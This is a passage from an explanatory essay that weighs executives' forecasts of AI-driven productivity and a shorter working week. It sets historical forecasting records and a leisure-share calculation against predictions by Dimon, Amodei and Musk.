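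The finance chiefs had nothing to sell by forecasting the stock market, so commercial interest cannot explain their overconfidence. An executive's forecast range, such as Jamie Dimon's "20, 30, 40 years", therefore deserves to be widened. The study is less useful for judging whether executives expect change too early, because share prices are hard for anyone to predict and the main error it found was that the ranges were too narrow.

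Commercial interest biases executives' forecasts toward faster progress. Redwood Research points out that Amodei had a reason to suggest both that his prediction had come true and that AI was progressing quickly. Tesla investors sued over the dates Musk had given for self-driving, but a federal judge dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting the company's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism.

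Sincere optimism about AI can still be biased. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join the companies developing them. The leaders of those companies would then be more optimistic than average even if they owned no shares. But the same companies also attract people who know what the next models can do, and Todd's scores suggest that this knowledge has recently helped forecasters more than outsiders' caution has.

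A forecast that serves the speaker's interests can be right or wrong. The executives at the 1955 hearings on automation had good reason to play down hopes of a shorter week and were right, while Elbert Gary had similar reasons in 1926 and was wrong.

### What a 28-hour week would take

The following calculation is not Dimon's or any economist's. It rearranges the leisure-share formula to find how many years a 40-hour week would take to fall to 28 hours, or three and a half eight-hour days:

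Years = ln(40 / 28) / (s × g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, s is the leisure share and g is yearly productivity growth. The logarithm of 40/28 is about 0.357. With productivity growth of 2 percent and the 16 percent leisure share that British men took between 1931 and 2011, the formula gives 0.357 / (0.16 × 0.02), or about 111 years. The table gives results for other values.

| Leisure share | Productivity grows 2% a year | 3% a year | 5% a year |
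|---|---|---|---|
| 16 percent | 111 years | 74 years | 45 years |
| 24 percent | 74 years | 50 years | 30 years |
| 40 percent | 45 years | 30 years | 18 years |

With growth and the leisure share at their historical values, the 28-hour week arrives in about 2137. Raising either growth to 5 percent or the leisure share to 40 percent moves that to about 2071, still later than the last of Dimon's dates. Raising both moves it to about 2044.

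The thirty-year version of his forecast could come true without both. It would come true if output per hour grew 5 percent a year and people took 24 percent of the gain as leisure, which is about the long-run share across countries. It would also come true with 3 percent growth if people took 40 percent. The main precedent for a 40 percent share is the period from 1913 to 1950. American records contain no thirty-year period of 5 percent growth, and the best long run since 1947 was about 2.8 percent a year, up to 1973. Thirty years at 5 percent would multiply output per hour about four and a half times, so people would produce roughly three times as much in 28 hours as they now do in 40.

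A leader who is right about AI is right only about the growth rate, which increases from left to right across the table. Moving to a lower row requires people to want more time off, or unions and governments to secure it for them. By the estimate given earlier, AI has added only about 1.7 percent in total to American output per hour since the start of 2023, while moving from 2 percent growth to 5 would take an extra three points every year.

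### If AI replaces workers outright

The best argument against relying on this history is that AI may not raise pay as earlier machines did. Those machines did part of a job and left the rest to a person, whose hour became more valuable. Pay rose, and workers could divide the gain between money and time off. If AI can do the whole job for less, employers have no reason to pay a person to do it. If an AI system could do an hour of bookkeeping for $2, for example, no firm would keep paying a bookkeeper $30 for it, and the bookkeeper would have no pay rise to exchange for time off.

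Amodei made this argument in the same conversation as his forecast about code. He said that programmers would become more productive as long as AI could not do small parts of their work, such as deciding what a program should do and judging whether its design was secure. He expected AI to eventually take over "all those little islands" and do everything that people can, in every industry. He said he was 70 or 80 percent confident that within two to four years models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any work a person can do remotely.

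Herbert Simon's argument from comparative advantage is less reassuring here, because people would still have work but it might pay very little.

Average hours would then fall because people lost their jobs. Suppose AI takes over 30 percent of the work of 100 people on 40-hour weeks, and their employer keeps 70 of them at 40 hours and lays off the other 30. The average across all 100 is then 28 hours, which matches Dimon's figure, but nobody works a 28-hour week. The official payroll average would still be 40, because it counts only people who have jobs.

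Current evidence counts against this happening soon. AI's share of Anthropic's code rose from under 10% to over 90% in about 19 months, and the company still needs engineers to direct and check the AI's work. US unemployment fell in the year to November 2026, and Todd finds no large effect of AI on employment so far. AI has therefore not replaced workers on a large scale, but Amodei's argument is about what happens once AI automates the last parts of a job. Until then, he too expects people to become more productive.

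Past false alarms, such as the Triple Revolution letter of 1964, are weaker evidence against executives' AI forecasts than they seem. Computers of that time could not replace most workers. The letter's failure shows that machines able to do so are coming much later than people expected, if at all, but not what would happen to jobs once they arrived.

Amodei offered a more hopeful comparison with chess. A computer beat the world champion almost thirty years ago, and today's champions are still celebrities, which shows that people value some things because a human does them. But chess supports only a few well-paid players, so it is poor evidence that human performance could employ most of the workforce. Physical work may offer workers more protection for now, since Amodei excluded parts of the physical world from his forecast.

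If AI does replace workers, that will not make the forecasts of a shorter week correct. Dimon, Musk and Jeff Bezos describe people who have comfortable incomes and more time. People who lose their jobs get the time without the income, unless a government or an employer shares the gains with them. Amodei said that the outcome would depend on policy choices. He thought the most divisive result would be if AI suddenly did a random half of all jobs, leaving half the population with no paid hours and the other half with as many as before. The possibility of replacement is a good reason to trust the historical leisure share less, but it does not support a forecast of a three-and-a-half-day week.

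### Weights by type of claim

Forecasts by the leaders of AI companies about what the technology will do deserve considerable weight. Their direction has been right, but for software over the next year or two a reader can allow up to three times as long as the speaker says. For machines that work in public places, Musk's record suggests allowing at least five times as long. Neither multiple has been tested on a forecast twenty years ahead, such as Musk's that work will be optional by 2035 to 2045. Forecasts without a date can't be adjusted this way or scored. For example, Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported in November 2026 that Anthropic saw a drastic acceleration as "imminent".

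A schedule that an executive announces for their own firm deserves more weight than any forecast, if the employer can impose it. Ford could, Leverhulme could not, and Kellogg's later reversed its decision. Claims about time saved within a firm deserve less weight. Fortune (2026) describes an executive whose staff can now build presentations in a day instead of a week, but whose team receives five times as many. The firm has therefore saved no time on building presentations, and its staff have more of them to read.

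Of the companies whose leaders forecast a shorter working week, only Microsoft is known to have tried one, in Japan, even though these companies got AI earlier than almost anyone and control their own schedules.

An executive's view of how long people across the economy will work deserves little more weight than anyone else's. At 2 percent growth and a 16 percent leisure share, a 40-hour week would fall to about 36.3 hours by 2056, the date Dimon gave in the spring of 2026. Only one of the nine earlier forecasts of a large cut in hours that can now be judged came true. A reader who gave Dimon's 28 hours a weight of one ninth, and the historical trend's 36.3 hours the rest, would expect about 35.4 hours. One ninth is a rough figure and may be too low, because people disproportionately remember extravagant forecasts. Doubling it would lower the estimate by less than another hour.
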